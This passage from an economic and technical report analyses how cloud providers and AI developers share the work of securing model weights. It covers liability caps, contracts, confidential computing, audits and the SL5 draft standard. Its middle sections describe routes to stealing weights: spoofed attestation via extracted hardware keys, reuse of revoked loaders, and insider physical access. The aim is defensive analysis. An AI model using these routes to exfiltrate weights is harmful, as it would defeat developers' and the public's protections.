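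Doubling the payment for each discovered theft would correct the provider's incentive, and sending the money to an outsider would keep the developer from profiting from a theft. But the outsider would have twice as much reason to hope for one. The provider would also have to pay more than the whole loss, and even the whole loss may be too much for it to pay.

### Why liability caps break these contracts

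Every contract in this section so far gets full effort from the provider by making it pay for the whole loss. If a cap limits its payment to a fraction of the loss, the provider puts in the same effort as it would if it bore only that fraction. Any cap below the full loss therefore leads to too little effort from the provider, whatever the developer does and whoever receives the money.

In the either-failure example, if a cap limits the provider's payment to a tenth of the loss, the provider's effort is only 0.15 under the best threshold contract. The developer's threshold also falls, from 0.6 to 0.36, because the developer's work protects less when the provider's side is weak. The risk is 57%, compared with 60% if neither company did anything. Paying an outsider leaves the risk at almost 58% under the same cap.

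A cap of half the loss is much less damaging. The provider then pays 50 after a breach, as under equal sharing, but only if the developer has met a standard of 0.55. This condition lowers the risk from 54.6% to 46.5%, so the audit is worth having even if the provider cannot pay in full.

Hui and colleagues found that caps generally do less harm to their two contracts than to contracts that pay third parties. Under their contracts, the provider can adjust the effort it requires from the client to suit its own weaker effort. When the provider pays a third party instead, the contract doesn't control the client's effort, so the cap distorts both parties' effort.

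They say liability may be capped because the provider cannot afford the loss or because the client will not pay the very high fee that unlimited liability would require. A promise to refund the fee is also a cap. It can never cover the whole loss, v, because the fee would then have to equal v, and a client that paid that much would gain nothing from the service.

Bankruptcy limits how much a provider can pay, even under a contract with no cap on liability. Google or Amazon could pay a very large claim. A newly launched cloud company such as Volta could promise to cover the loss of a frontier model only because it would never be able to pay in full. The promise would give it no more reason to protect the weights than a promise to pay everything it had.

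### Negligence rules

Hui and colleagues modelled their contracts on two rules in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Both rules apply to accidents that either side could have helped to prevent. Under contributory negligence, victims get nothing if their own carelessness contributed to the harm, which resembles the threshold contract. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the compensation according to each side's part in causing the harm, as the variable contract does.

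American courts seldom apply comparative negligence to broken contracts. Cooter and Porat describe an exception, in which a company sued a supplier over defective concrete on a bridge and recovered only a quarter of its losses because its own crew had worked inefficiently and the weather had been bad. Cooter and Porat think comparative negligence is a poor substitute for the contract they propose when nobody can prove what each side did. Liquidated damages, a sum that the parties fix in advance, do not solve the problem either, because a developer that will receive a fixed sum after a theft has a reason to keep its losses down but too little reason to help the provider prevent the theft.

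A negligence rule can also apply to the provider, so that it pays only if it fell short of a required standard and the developer otherwise bears its own loss. The developer then has a full incentive to take care, because it expects the provider to meet the standard and so expects no compensation. The provider meets the standard as long as falling short would cost it more than it would save.

This rule needs a much smaller payment than the threshold contract. In the separate-parts example, the provider's first-best effort costs it 4.5, and a penalty of about 9 after a breach is enough to make that effort worthwhile. In the either-failure example, the penalty is about 13. Both are far below the loss of 100, so this rule might still work under a cap on payments that would make the threshold contract unworkable. If only one theft in five were discovered, the penalties would have to be five times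 as large, about 45 and 66, which is still less than the loss. However, the developer would put in less effort if undiscovered thefts did not hurt the developer.

Lawmakers could also set the standard higher than the two companies would choose, to account for harm to everyone else. Raising the provider's standard from 0.3 to 0.6 in the separate-parts example would increase its effort cost from 4.5 to 18, and a penalty of about 37 would enforce it.

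A smaller penalty requires a more accurate audit. With the kind of error that Hui and colleagues assume, a penalty of 100 in the separate-parts example would keep the provider at its first-best effort of 0.3 even if audits were off by as much as 1.4, which is more than the whole scale of effort. A penalty of 10 would do so only if audits were never off by more than 0.14. The audit would also have to cover the provider's firmware, staff and buildings, which the developer is badly placed to inspect.

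## What cloud agreements and reputation do to each side's incentives

Under the agreements that cloud companies offer ordinary customers, a developer would recover little of its loss if the provider's carelessness let a thief take its weights. Most of these agreements limit compensation to a year's fees and exclude lost profits, which would make up most of the loss. In the models so far, a provider with so little at stake would make almost no effort to protect the weights. Real providers make a good deal of effort, so they must have another reason, most likely the damage that a theft would do to their own business.

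### What the standard agreements cover

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content (AWS, 2026). Customers must configure the services properly and protect their own accounts, and AWS does not guarantee that this content will be secure. If AWS breaks the agreement, it pays no more than the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

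Another clause, which matters more for model weights, exempts both sides from liability for lost profits, revenues or customers, and for the value of the customer's content. A developer whose weights have been copied still has the originals, so nearly all of its loss is customers and profits that go elsewhere. It might recover the cost of an investigation, but not the value of the model.

Google Cloud's terms, as of April 2026, have the same 12-month limit and exclude lost revenue, profits and goodwill. Google treats customers' data as confidential, but a breach of confidentiality is not one of the few exceptions to the limit. Google's own infringement of a customer's intellectual property is an exception. That would presumably apply if Google copied a developer's model for its own use, but not if a thief copied it.

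Microsoft's March 2019 Online Subscription Agreement was still on its Azure website in September 2026. It limits direct damages to 12 months' payments and excludes lost revenue and lost business information. Another Microsoft agreement, in Law Insider's database of contract clauses, applies a 12-month limit to each incident.

Oracle's contract for SuiteSuccess, a business software service, also has a 12-month limit and excludes indirect losses, according to Mondaq's *How Oracle Attempts to Limit Its Liability*. Oracle's contracts for renting out computers may differ. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) have the same limit and include no promise that the service will be secure. Under these terms, customers are solely responsible for any unauthorised access to their accounts.

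The usual liability limit, a year's fees, can be very large for a frontier developer. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, which would put the limit at $15 billion. That is 5% of a $300 billion loss or 30% of a $50 billion loss. But if the contract also had the usual exclusions, the payment would probably be far below the limit.

Unlike the loss share in the models, these agreements also require the customer to show that the provider broke a promise before it receives anything. A provider can keep a promise to take "reasonable" measures and still be breached by a capable attacker.

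### What two developers negotiated

Large developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of the terms are secret. Public accounts of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft describe the sums, dates and cancellation rights, but not who would pay if the weights were stolen. More is known about two of CoreWeave's contracts, because CoreWeave filed redacted copies with the US securities regulator.

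Under CoreWeave's May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, OpenAI is responsible for securing its own software and data, except where CoreWeave causes an incident by falling short of agreed security standards. Each company has one liability cap for ordinary breaches of contract and another for security failures. CoreWeave redacted both amounts, but in contracts of this kind the security cap is normally higher.

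The security standards must be at least as strict as those the industry recognises for similar cloud services. If OpenAI wants stricter ones, it can request them as a new feature and pay CoreWeave's costs plus a margin, and CoreWeave must agree unless the request is impracticable. This lets OpenAI buy security work that it can describe precisely, but hidden effort remains a problem for work that it cannot describe or check.

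Liability is uncapped for some failures, including gross negligence and breaches of confidentiality. Each company must protect the other's confidential information from outsiders at least as carefully as it protects its own. If a thief took OpenAI's weights because CoreWeave had been careless, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave had breached this duty. If a court agreed, CoreWeave might have to pay for the whole loss, or as much of it as it could afford.

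CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta rules out the argument that a security failure is a breach of confidentiality, so CoreWeave's liability for one is capped. Meta also cannot recover lost profits or goodwill after a security failure. CoreWeave may therefore have much more to lose if OpenAI's weights were stolen than if Meta's were, although it may guard both in similar ways.

The OpenAI contract also has a rule for lawsuits by outsiders, such as people whose personal data was in the stolen files. If both companies fell short of their security duties, each pays in proportion to its part in causing the incident. The rule is a contractual form of comparative negligence, but it does not cover OpenAI's own loss from the theft.

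OpenAI got much better terms from CoreWeave than ordinary customers do, who get no promise of security. Anthropic's contracts with the three largest cloud companies probably also differ from the published agreements, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

### A low cap in the running example

Suppose that a cap limits the provider's payment to 5% of the developer's loss, and that the provider has no other reason to prevent a theft. In the either-failure example, where a thief needs to get past only one company's defences, the conditions for the two efforts are

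57 × q_C = 100 × q_D²

3 × q_D = 100 × q_C²

The developer's effort is then about 0.21 and the provider's about 0.08. The breach risk is 59%, compared with 60% if neither company made any effort and 38.4% at the first best. The developer still bears 95% of the loss, but it makes little effort because a thief can get in so easily through the provider.

A low cap does less damage when the defences combine in other ways. With separate parts, the risk is 51% under any split. If the thief must get past both companies, the risk is 26%, lower than the 35.5% under equal sharing. The developer then does nearly all the security work and has a strong reason to do it. But the either-failure form is probably the closest fit for weights.

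The same small payment can achieve more if the provider owes it only after falling short of a standard, as in the OpenAI contract. In the either-failure example, a penalty of 5 would be too small to enforce the first-best effort, because a provider that ignored the standard would save 7.2 in effort and expect to pay at most 3, but a penalty of about 13 would be enough. The blacked-out cap in the OpenAI contract could therefore be far below the value of the weights and still enforce that effort, provided that the standard is strict enough and somebody can prove that the provider failed to meet it.

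### A loss of the provider's own

Cloud providers spend heavily on security, though with such low caps they would hardly bother if compensation were their only motive. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft promised to invest $20 billion in cybersecurity over five years, and Google promised $10 billion. Some of that money went into security products they sell, but the sums are still hard to reconcile with an effort of 0.08.

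The model leaves out what a breach costs the provider directly. Let R be this loss, which includes customers who leave, contracts that the provider fails to win and harm to its other services. The provider's expected payoff becomes

fee − (βv + R)P − K_C(q_C)

In the either-failure example, the conditions for the two efforts are now

(1 − β)v × a × q_C = c × q_D²

(βv + R) × a × q_D = c × q_C²

Multiplying the two equations together and then dividing both sides by c² × q_D × q_C gives

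q_D × q_C = a² × (1 − β)v × (βv + R) / c²

The product on the left side is the chance that both defences hold against an attack, so the breach risk is *a* times one minus this product. The formula holds if neither effort reaches its maximum of 1.

The next table shows the results for a provider that pays no compensation at all, so that β = 0.

| Provider's own loss R | Developer's effort | Provider's effort | Breach risk |
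|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 57.8% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 54.6% |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 49.2% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 38.4% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 16.8% |

If R is 100, the same as the developer's loss, each company makes an effort of 0.6. A single owner that would lose only 100 from a theft would choose the same effort for both halves of its system, so in this case split hosting protects the weights equally well without any compensation clause or audit.

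Compensation moves part of a fixed loss from one company to the other, whereas the provider's reputational loss, R, is additional, and the developer still bears all of its own loss. Whether split hosting makes the weights less safe therefore depends on whether it divides one loss between two companies or adds a second company with its own loss.

Double moral hazard persists even when R is large. With R at 100, a theft costs the two companies 200 in total, and full effort by both would be best for them jointly. But each still ignores the other's loss, so each makes less than full effort. The comparison also assumes a single owner with no cloud customers. An owner with cloud customers would lose both v and R in a theft.

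R also changes which loss share is best. In the formula, the risk is lowest when (1 − β)v × (βv + R) is as large as possible. The two factors always add up to v + R, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

β = ½(1 − R/v)

This share also minimizes the two companies' combined costs. The provider should pay half of the developer's loss if R is 0, a quarter if R is 50 and nothing if R is 100. With R at 100, making the provider pay half would raise the breach risk from 38.4% to 43.8%, because it would weaken the developer's incentive to protect the weights more than it would strengthen the provider's.

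Low liability caps would therefore be the right terms for a provider whose own loss was close to the developer's, so they are not proof that cloud contracts neglect security. But they were probably not chosen for this reason. AWS offers the same terms to someone storing personal photos, whose losses are unrelated to what AWS would lose if a frontier model's weights were stolen.

### How much providers lose after a breach

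Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier argued in *Russia’s Hacking Success Shows How Vulnerable the Cloud Is* (Schneier on Security, 2021) that R is usually small. They wrote that customers bear most of the losses from cloud breaches and that providers generally do not lose large numbers of customers afterwards. Customers have little influence over how a provider builds its systems and are unlikely to know about flaws in its servers, which makes it hard for them to choose the safer company.

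The Sunburst campaign, which came to light in late 2020, supports them. Russian hackers entered many organisations through SolarWinds software, then abused Microsoft's identity services to reach cloud accounts. A year later, Lawfare wrote that SolarWinds faced lawsuits, its name had become a byword for the campaign, and competitors were advertising their products as safer, while Microsoft had thrived.

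Microsoft might have grown even faster without the breach, so the comparison does not prove that the breach did it no harm. But the comparison suggests that R depends on which company the public blames and how easily customers can replace that company's product. Smaller cloud companies may resemble SolarWinds, while Google and Amazon are probably more like Microsoft.

Share prices give some evidence that breaches hurt companies. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies announcing an internet security breach lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days. If a cloud company worth $3 trillion lost the same percentage, its shareholders would lose $63 billion, which might be as much as the developer lost. That is a generous estimate of R, because the study is old, most of the companies in it were far smaller than today's cloud giants, and a fall over two days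 may soon reverse.

### Why customers stay

Customers may stay because leaving is difficult. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that Microsoft's licensing has effectively removed customers' choice to switch by bundling products and restricting the use of Microsoft software on other companies' clouds. Such licensing matters less to an AI developer, which mainly needs chips and electricity and writes much of its own software.

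Long contracts are a bigger obstacle for developers. Oracle does not let customers cancel cloud orders unless the agreement or the order allows it. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta let the customer leave over a serious breach of contract only if CoreWeave fails to fix it within a set period. A provider that let a thief in and then repaired the flaw might therefore keep the customer.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon will likewise receive their minimum payments from Anthropic even if Anthropic loses confidence in their security, or loses so many customers after a theft that it no longer needs all the computers. SpaceX risks more because its contract is easier to leave. But while AI chips are scarce, even SpaceX could probably find another customer quickly.

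The prospect of future contracts also gives a provider a reason to protect a developer's weights. Herr and Schneier wrote about ordinary cloud customers, most of whom know little about security and spend too little for any one of them to matter to a provider. Frontier developers are few, employ their own security experts and sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. A developer with several suppliers, such as Anthropic, could punish a careless provider by placing its next order elsewhere, without breaking an existing contract.

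This threat should work best on a young cloud company that depends on one or two developers, because a publicised theft might ruin it. But as with compensation, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In the running example, if the provider's whole business is worth 25, R cannot be more than 25, so the breach risk is at least 54.6% when the provider pays no compensation.

### Losses other than customers

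A large provider may worry more about its own systems than about losing a tenant. For example, a flaw in the firmware of Google's chips could expose Google's own models as well as Anthropic's, so Google has a strong reason to fix it regardless of its obligations to Anthropic. That reason does not apply to guards or network monitoring at a site that only Anthropic uses.

Competition, however, could reduce Google's R, because some of Anthropic's customers might move to Gemini if a theft damaged Anthropic. Google might also lose from the theft, because a foreign competitor with a copy of Claude would compete with Gemini too.

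A provider that owns 10% of the developer loses 10 through its shares when the developer loses 100. This loss adds to R without weakening the developer's motive, because the developer's managers still act for all of its shareholders.

### Thefts that stay secret

A provider's reputation suffers only if people hear about the theft, and a state that copies weights will try to keep it secret. The contracts also limit how much other customers can learn. CoreWeave must tell Meta about a security incident immediately, but it needs Meta's approval to tell anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. Meta may also want to keep a theft secret, since it would embarrass both companies. OpenAI is allowed to test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses but must keep the results confidential. A developer choosing between cloud companies therefore cannot rely on hearing about their past failures.

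Suppose a public theft would cost the provider 100, but only one theft in five becomes public. R is then 20 on average. If the developer loses 100 whether or not the theft becomes public, the breach risk in the either-failure example is 55.7%, compared with 38.4% if every theft became public. If secret thefts don't hurt the developer either, both companies act as if a theft cost them only 20, and the risk is 59.1%, about the same as with the 5% cap and no reputation to protect.

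A duty to pay compensation gives a provider a reason not to look for thefts that have already succeeded, and so does fear for its reputation. Reputation may matter more, because no contract limits how many customers can leave.

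## How far developer and provider can check each other's security

The shortfall in the models arises because neither company can see the other's effort. Making one side's effort visible is enough to remove it. A developer that could inspect its provider's work beforehand could write the required level into the contract and withhold its weights until the provider reached it. In the either-failure example, where a thief needs to get past only one company, the contract would require an effort of 0.6 from the provider but no compensation after a breach. The developer would then bear the whole loss, so it would also choose 0.6, and the breach risk would be 38.4%, the same as at the first best.

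Checking beforehand also helps against thefts that nobody discovers. Suppose half of all thefts are never discovered and those thefts do not hurt the developer. With hidden effort and equal sharing, each company's effort in this example falls to 0.15 and the risk is almost 59%. If the developer can verify the provider's effort of 0.6, the developer's own effort falls only to 0.42 and the risk is about 45%.

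In practice each company can check some of the other's work.

| Security work | How the other company can check it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's server software | Attestation | Undiscovered flaws in approved software |
| Provider's limits on remote access by its staff | Outside review of the design | Changes since the review |
| Provider's guards, technicians and repairs | Site visits and audits | What happens between visits |
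| Provider's repair of flaws | Published notices | Flaws it fixes without a notice |
| Developer's permissions and login settings | Records in the provider's login system | Whether each person needs the access |
| Developer's laptops, vetting and code review | Audits and published reports | Most daily practice |

### What attestation confirms

To run a model, a computer needs the unencrypted weights in its memory. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes that developer's hosted service, an infrastructure provider can read anything in a machine's memory unless the machine uses confidential computing. Confidential computing uses hardware features to create a protected compartment, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read.

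Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could run its model in such a compartment on someone else's computer. Pattern Labs is a security company that now goes by the name Irregular. The main steps are these:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the provider. A separate key server holds the key.
2. The provider's machine starts a compartment containing a small program that can decrypt and run a model. The hardware disables debugging tools, which could otherwise reveal what is in memory.
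3. A security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and signs the fingerprints with a key built into the hardware. The signed document is the attestation. It also contains a temporary public key, whose private half never leaves the compartment.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the developer has approved.
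5. If they match, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it over. Only the compartment can unlock it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the compartment and lets out only the model's answers.

A fingerprint is useful only if the developer knows which program it identifies. Both companies can read the program's source code, but whichever one builds the working program from it could secretly add something. One solution is a build process that always produces an identical program from the same code. Each company can then build the program itself and compare fingerprints, without having to trust the other's build.

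The program also has to stay small enough to inspect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a summary of the same work, describes a loader that does little except decrypt data, pass it to the AI chip and return encrypted results. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the compartment, where engineers can change it often without endangering the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

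### How attestation changes the routes to the weights

With these protections, a provider insider who tries to steal the weights must also defeat the hardware or trick the key server, which moves this kind of theft from the either-failure form towards the both-failures form.

Security depends heavily on who runs the key server. The provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, since it can usually check attestations already. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same by editing the rule that says who may decrypt. A failure at either company would therefore again be enough to expose the weights.

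The developer can instead run a key server on its own machines. This removes the key from the provider's control, but the developer has to build the server securely, protect its connection to the data centre and check attestations correctly. A third option is to generate the key inside the compartment and keep it there. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5, its two highest security levels, in effect require this.

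Attestation does little about failures on the developer's side. It proves that a machine is running software the developer approved, so a thief who gets malicious code approved will pass every check. The computers on which engineers write and build the loader therefore become valuable targets, as do old versions of the loader. If the developer replaces a flawed loader but forgets to withdraw the old version's permission to receive the key, an attacker can run the old version and exploit the flaw. A provider would find it hard to tell whether the developer had withdrawn that permission.

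Attestation does not prove that permitted operations are safe in combination. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker might combine several of them in a way that leaks the weights. Current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft suggests either having the chip's firmware check the order of operations or bundling them into larger blocks that engineers have verified as safe.

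The 2025 design also covers only a finished model that is answering questions, not one in training. An unencrypted backup of the weights would defeat it.

### What happens when the thief can open the machine

Attestation still depends on promises that the developer cannot check remotely. The provider has to guarantee that nobody has copied the hardware's signing key and that the chip measures the software accurately. Anthropic wrote that it would rely on its providers for now for physical security and for the software that separates customers on a machine, because the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. It described the project as early-stage.

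Research since 2025 has made the physical part look weaker. It has shown that a person who can open a server and attach fairly cheap equipment between the processor and its memory can recover secrets from the protected compartments of widely used processors. In some cases the secrets included keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a thief can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the key server will release the key to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial chips generally leave physical attacks out of the threats they promise to stop.

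Hardware memory protection can also weaken the provider's incentive to stop insiders. The following calculation uses the running example's figures for the provider-insider route alone and assumes that the provider pays half of the loss. The provider's effort is the share of insiders that its access controls stop. Without memory protection, it chooses an effort of 0.3, and the breach risk is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Hardware that stops 80% of the insiders who get past the provider would reduce the risk to 8.4% if the provider changed nothing. But the same effort now prevents only a fifth as much loss, so the provider cuts its effort to 0.06, and the risk is 11.3%.

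That is still a large improvement. But if the insider works for a state and brings equipment that the hardware stops only 10% of the time, the risk is 0.6 × 0.94 × 0.9, or 51%, which is higher than with no memory protection. The risk is higher because the provider relaxed its physical security, trusting hardware that rarely stops the attacker who matters most. A contract that introduces confidential computing should therefore also specify the level of physical security, so that the provider cannot quietly economise on it.

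If a developer uses many kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, a thief can choose the least protected kind. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected compartment in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in either can undermine the other.

### Audits and certificates

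Nobody can attest to a security guard. For physical security and staff, a developer has to rely on visits, contracts and reports by outsiders.

The most common security report is SOC 2 Type 2, in which an accountant tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a sound system for managing information security. Both catch ordinary neglect, such as accounts that stay open after an employee leaves. But a company largely chooses which controls the SOC 2 auditor examines, and the auditor tests samples of them. Neither measures how long the controls would withstand an intelligence service.

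Some reviews go deeper. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the technology under its rented machines, so that its own staff have no way to log in and read a customer's data, and it guarantees this in its service terms. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this as an example of outside verification, because customers would find it hard to check such a claim themselves. A review of this kind covers remote and administrative access, but not what a technician with tools could do to the hardware.

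Even an audit that misses most shortfalls in effort can deter them if it takes place whether or not there has been a breach. In the separate-parts example with equal sharing, a provider that makes an effort of 0.15 instead of 0.3 saves 3.375 in costs and pays 2.25 more in expected compensation, so it gains 1.125. If a yearly audit has a one-in-ten chance of catching the shortfall, a penalty above 11.25 makes it unprofitable. Contracts that verify effort only after a breach deter less as breaches become rarer, a problem that routine audits avoid. However, a provider may fix problems just before the auditor arrives, and the audit can penalise only failures that are on its checklist.

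### The SL5 standard and other attempts at a checklist

The SL5 draft is the most demanding attempt so far to write that checklist. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

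Some of its requirements would let both companies see security effort that is otherwise hidden. Weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would hold even if other defences failed. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter the secure area unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, would need a continuous escort and leave a record of their activities. Under split hosting, a developer could insist on supplying one of the two people, who could then observe what the provider's technicians do.

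The draft would also make the AI chips less dependent on their host. Each chip would have to block access to its memory regardless of what the host's software did, check the identity of other chips before exchanging data, and resist physical tampering. Existing chips don't fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware features take years to develop and that customers have to press for them before a chip's design is final.

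The draft is less strict about inspection than about construction. Its rules are based on those for US government secure rooms, but the government approves those rooms itself, whereas the draft has the chief security officer or the site manager approve the facility. If the provider's own officer approved the building, the developer would again have to trust the provider. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

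RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same problem by proposing purpose-built SL5 sites with one-way data links. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, favours using hardware to enforce custody of the weights, partly because governments could then verify each other's commitments about who can use a model.

The US standards agency, NIST, has also started work on AI data centre security. A NIST workshop programme (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft, looks for security gaps at these sites and makes basic recommendations. A law firm's note, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft carries out a call for technical standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Foundation for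 American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that the threats to such sites include states and sophisticated insiders, the two threats that ordinary certification tests for least.

IAPS expects a good standard to let companies prove their security to customers and insurers. That would give providers a reason to exceed the minimum, since a developer can now hardly tell a careful provider from one that only claims to be. But the NIST document is a draft analysis and the SL5 text is at version 0.1, so a developer cannot yet demand a certificate under either.

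### Whether the White House accord reaches the hosts

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

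Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are not among the six companies in the accord. An auditor working for Anthropic could ask what evidence Amazon has given Anthropic, but would need Amazon's consent to inspect an Amazon data centre. Google and SpaceX are among the six and also host Anthropic's models. Their auditors might examine the computers they rent out, or only how they develop and control their own AI, depending on standards that nobody has published yet. Unless those standards explicitly cover hosting, the accord will probably reveal more about developers' effort than about providers'.

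### Flaws that providers fix quietly

Developers could also judge a provider's effort by its past security failures, if they could find out about them. A company that sells software for customers to install has to announce a flaw, because otherwise nobody would install the fix. A cloud provider can often fix its own systems without telling anyone. Microsoft and Google have promised to publish critical flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical. Lesser flaws may go unpublished, even though a capable attacker can combine several of them into a serious one.

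Published numbers are also hard to interpret. A provider that announces 40 flaws in a year may write careless software, or it may search harder than a rival that announces five. If customers penalize providers for announcing more flaws, providers have a reason to search less or publish less. A developer could learn more from how quickly a provider repairs flaws that outsiders report, since the provider does not control when those reports arrive. The developer could also ask for a confidential list of repairs, which would help it choose a host without helping attackers. Either would show how the provider responds to known flaws, but not how hard it searches for unknown ones.

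### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

A public argument in November 2025 showed how hard it is for outsiders to establish even what a developer has promised. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risky models, Anthropic then promised strong protection, which it calls ASL-3, for the weights of its more capable models against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. In May 2025, it had revised the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers covered, meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

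Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Model weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and Anthropic's models were running in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An espionage team backed by a senior executive at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought that a competent team could then extract the weights. He estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, but he objected that the policy committed Anthropic to protecting against such teams regardless of how likely they were to try.

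Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead said that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. As security specialists often do, he took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka and the people he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. By his estimate, the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats Anthropic promised to resist, and the narrower one only 50 to 100.

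Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and doubted that the partners had thousands of them. This narrowed the exclusion but revived the original complaint, because the policy would have to cover an attack by a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he was not confident of it.

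Another participant defended the providers, citing the design of Amazon's Nitro System and the NCC Group review, and argued that physical proximity to a server is not the same as access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks. Later research on memory protection supports him, although it does not show that anyone could carry out such an attack unnoticed in an Amazon data centre. Critics also objected that such a theft would be a serious crime and that a cloud company would lose far more from it than it could gain.

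That objection is weaker when the thief is a state. An intelligence service that recruits a technician does not care what happens to the technician's employer, and the technician can reach the same machines. So it matters how many people have that access and how closely the provider watches them, even if no cloud executive would ever order a theft. Anthropic may know this about each of its providers, but the contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell. If it does, it can see more of the provider's effort than the public can, and the moral hazard models apply less well than they appear to from outside.

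### What Anthropic's 2026 reports add

Karnofsky said that he would push for a clearer policy, but the next version, which took effect in 2026, was less detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains that earlier versions listed required controls and that the company had found these lists too rigid. The new version keeps the general aim of protecting weights from most attackers. It gives Anthropic more freedom to adapt, but outsiders have fewer specific promises to check.

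The report still excludes sophisticated insiders and defines them almost as before, by access to "systems that process model weights". Its appendix on weight security does not say whether a provider's staff count as such insiders. If they do, a technician with regular access to the servers is outside the threats that Anthropic's protections are meant to stop, and defence against that technician depends largely on the provider's hidden effort. If they do not, Anthropic has to be able to resist them, as Habryka argued. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly the same passage and leaves the same question open.

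Most of the ten controls in the appendix concern Anthropic's own employees and devices. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain them. None covers the provider's guards, technicians or firmware. Several, such as the rules on where weights may be stored and the rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved networks, work only if the provider's systems enforce them correctly. A flaw in the provider's login system could therefore disable some of the developer's best defences, however carefully the developer had configured them.

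A provider would learn little from these reports about Anthropic's effort. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists ten controls, but the company removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, and showing them to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality is a reasonable compromise. It planned to give some reviewers the unredacted sabotage report and ask them whether the redactions were justified. A provider could ask for similar access, though Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic.

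The policy sets security goals well beyond its current protections. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a plan to complete "moonshot" security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers before Anthropic's models can greatly speed up AI research. The policy also recommends that, by then, the whole industry keep the risk from stolen weights low even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. To meet that recommendation, a developer that rents computers would need either hardware that withstands attacks by the provider's technicians or a reliable way to check on them, because vetting its own staff would not be enough.

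## What breaches and studies show about shared security

Investigators often learn after a breach which precautions each company had skipped. Three thefts of customer data from cloud services are unusually well documented in public. In two of them, either the provider or its customers could have stopped the thieves, and in the third only the provider could have prevented the break-in.

### Capital One on Amazon's cloud

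In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied records of Capital One credit card applicants from storage that the bank rented from Amazon. The bank did not confirm the theft until July 19, according to ORX News. The theft affected about 98 million Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). *Capital One to settle 2019 data breach class action lawsuit* (2022) notes that investigators caught Thompson quickly, in part because of boasts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

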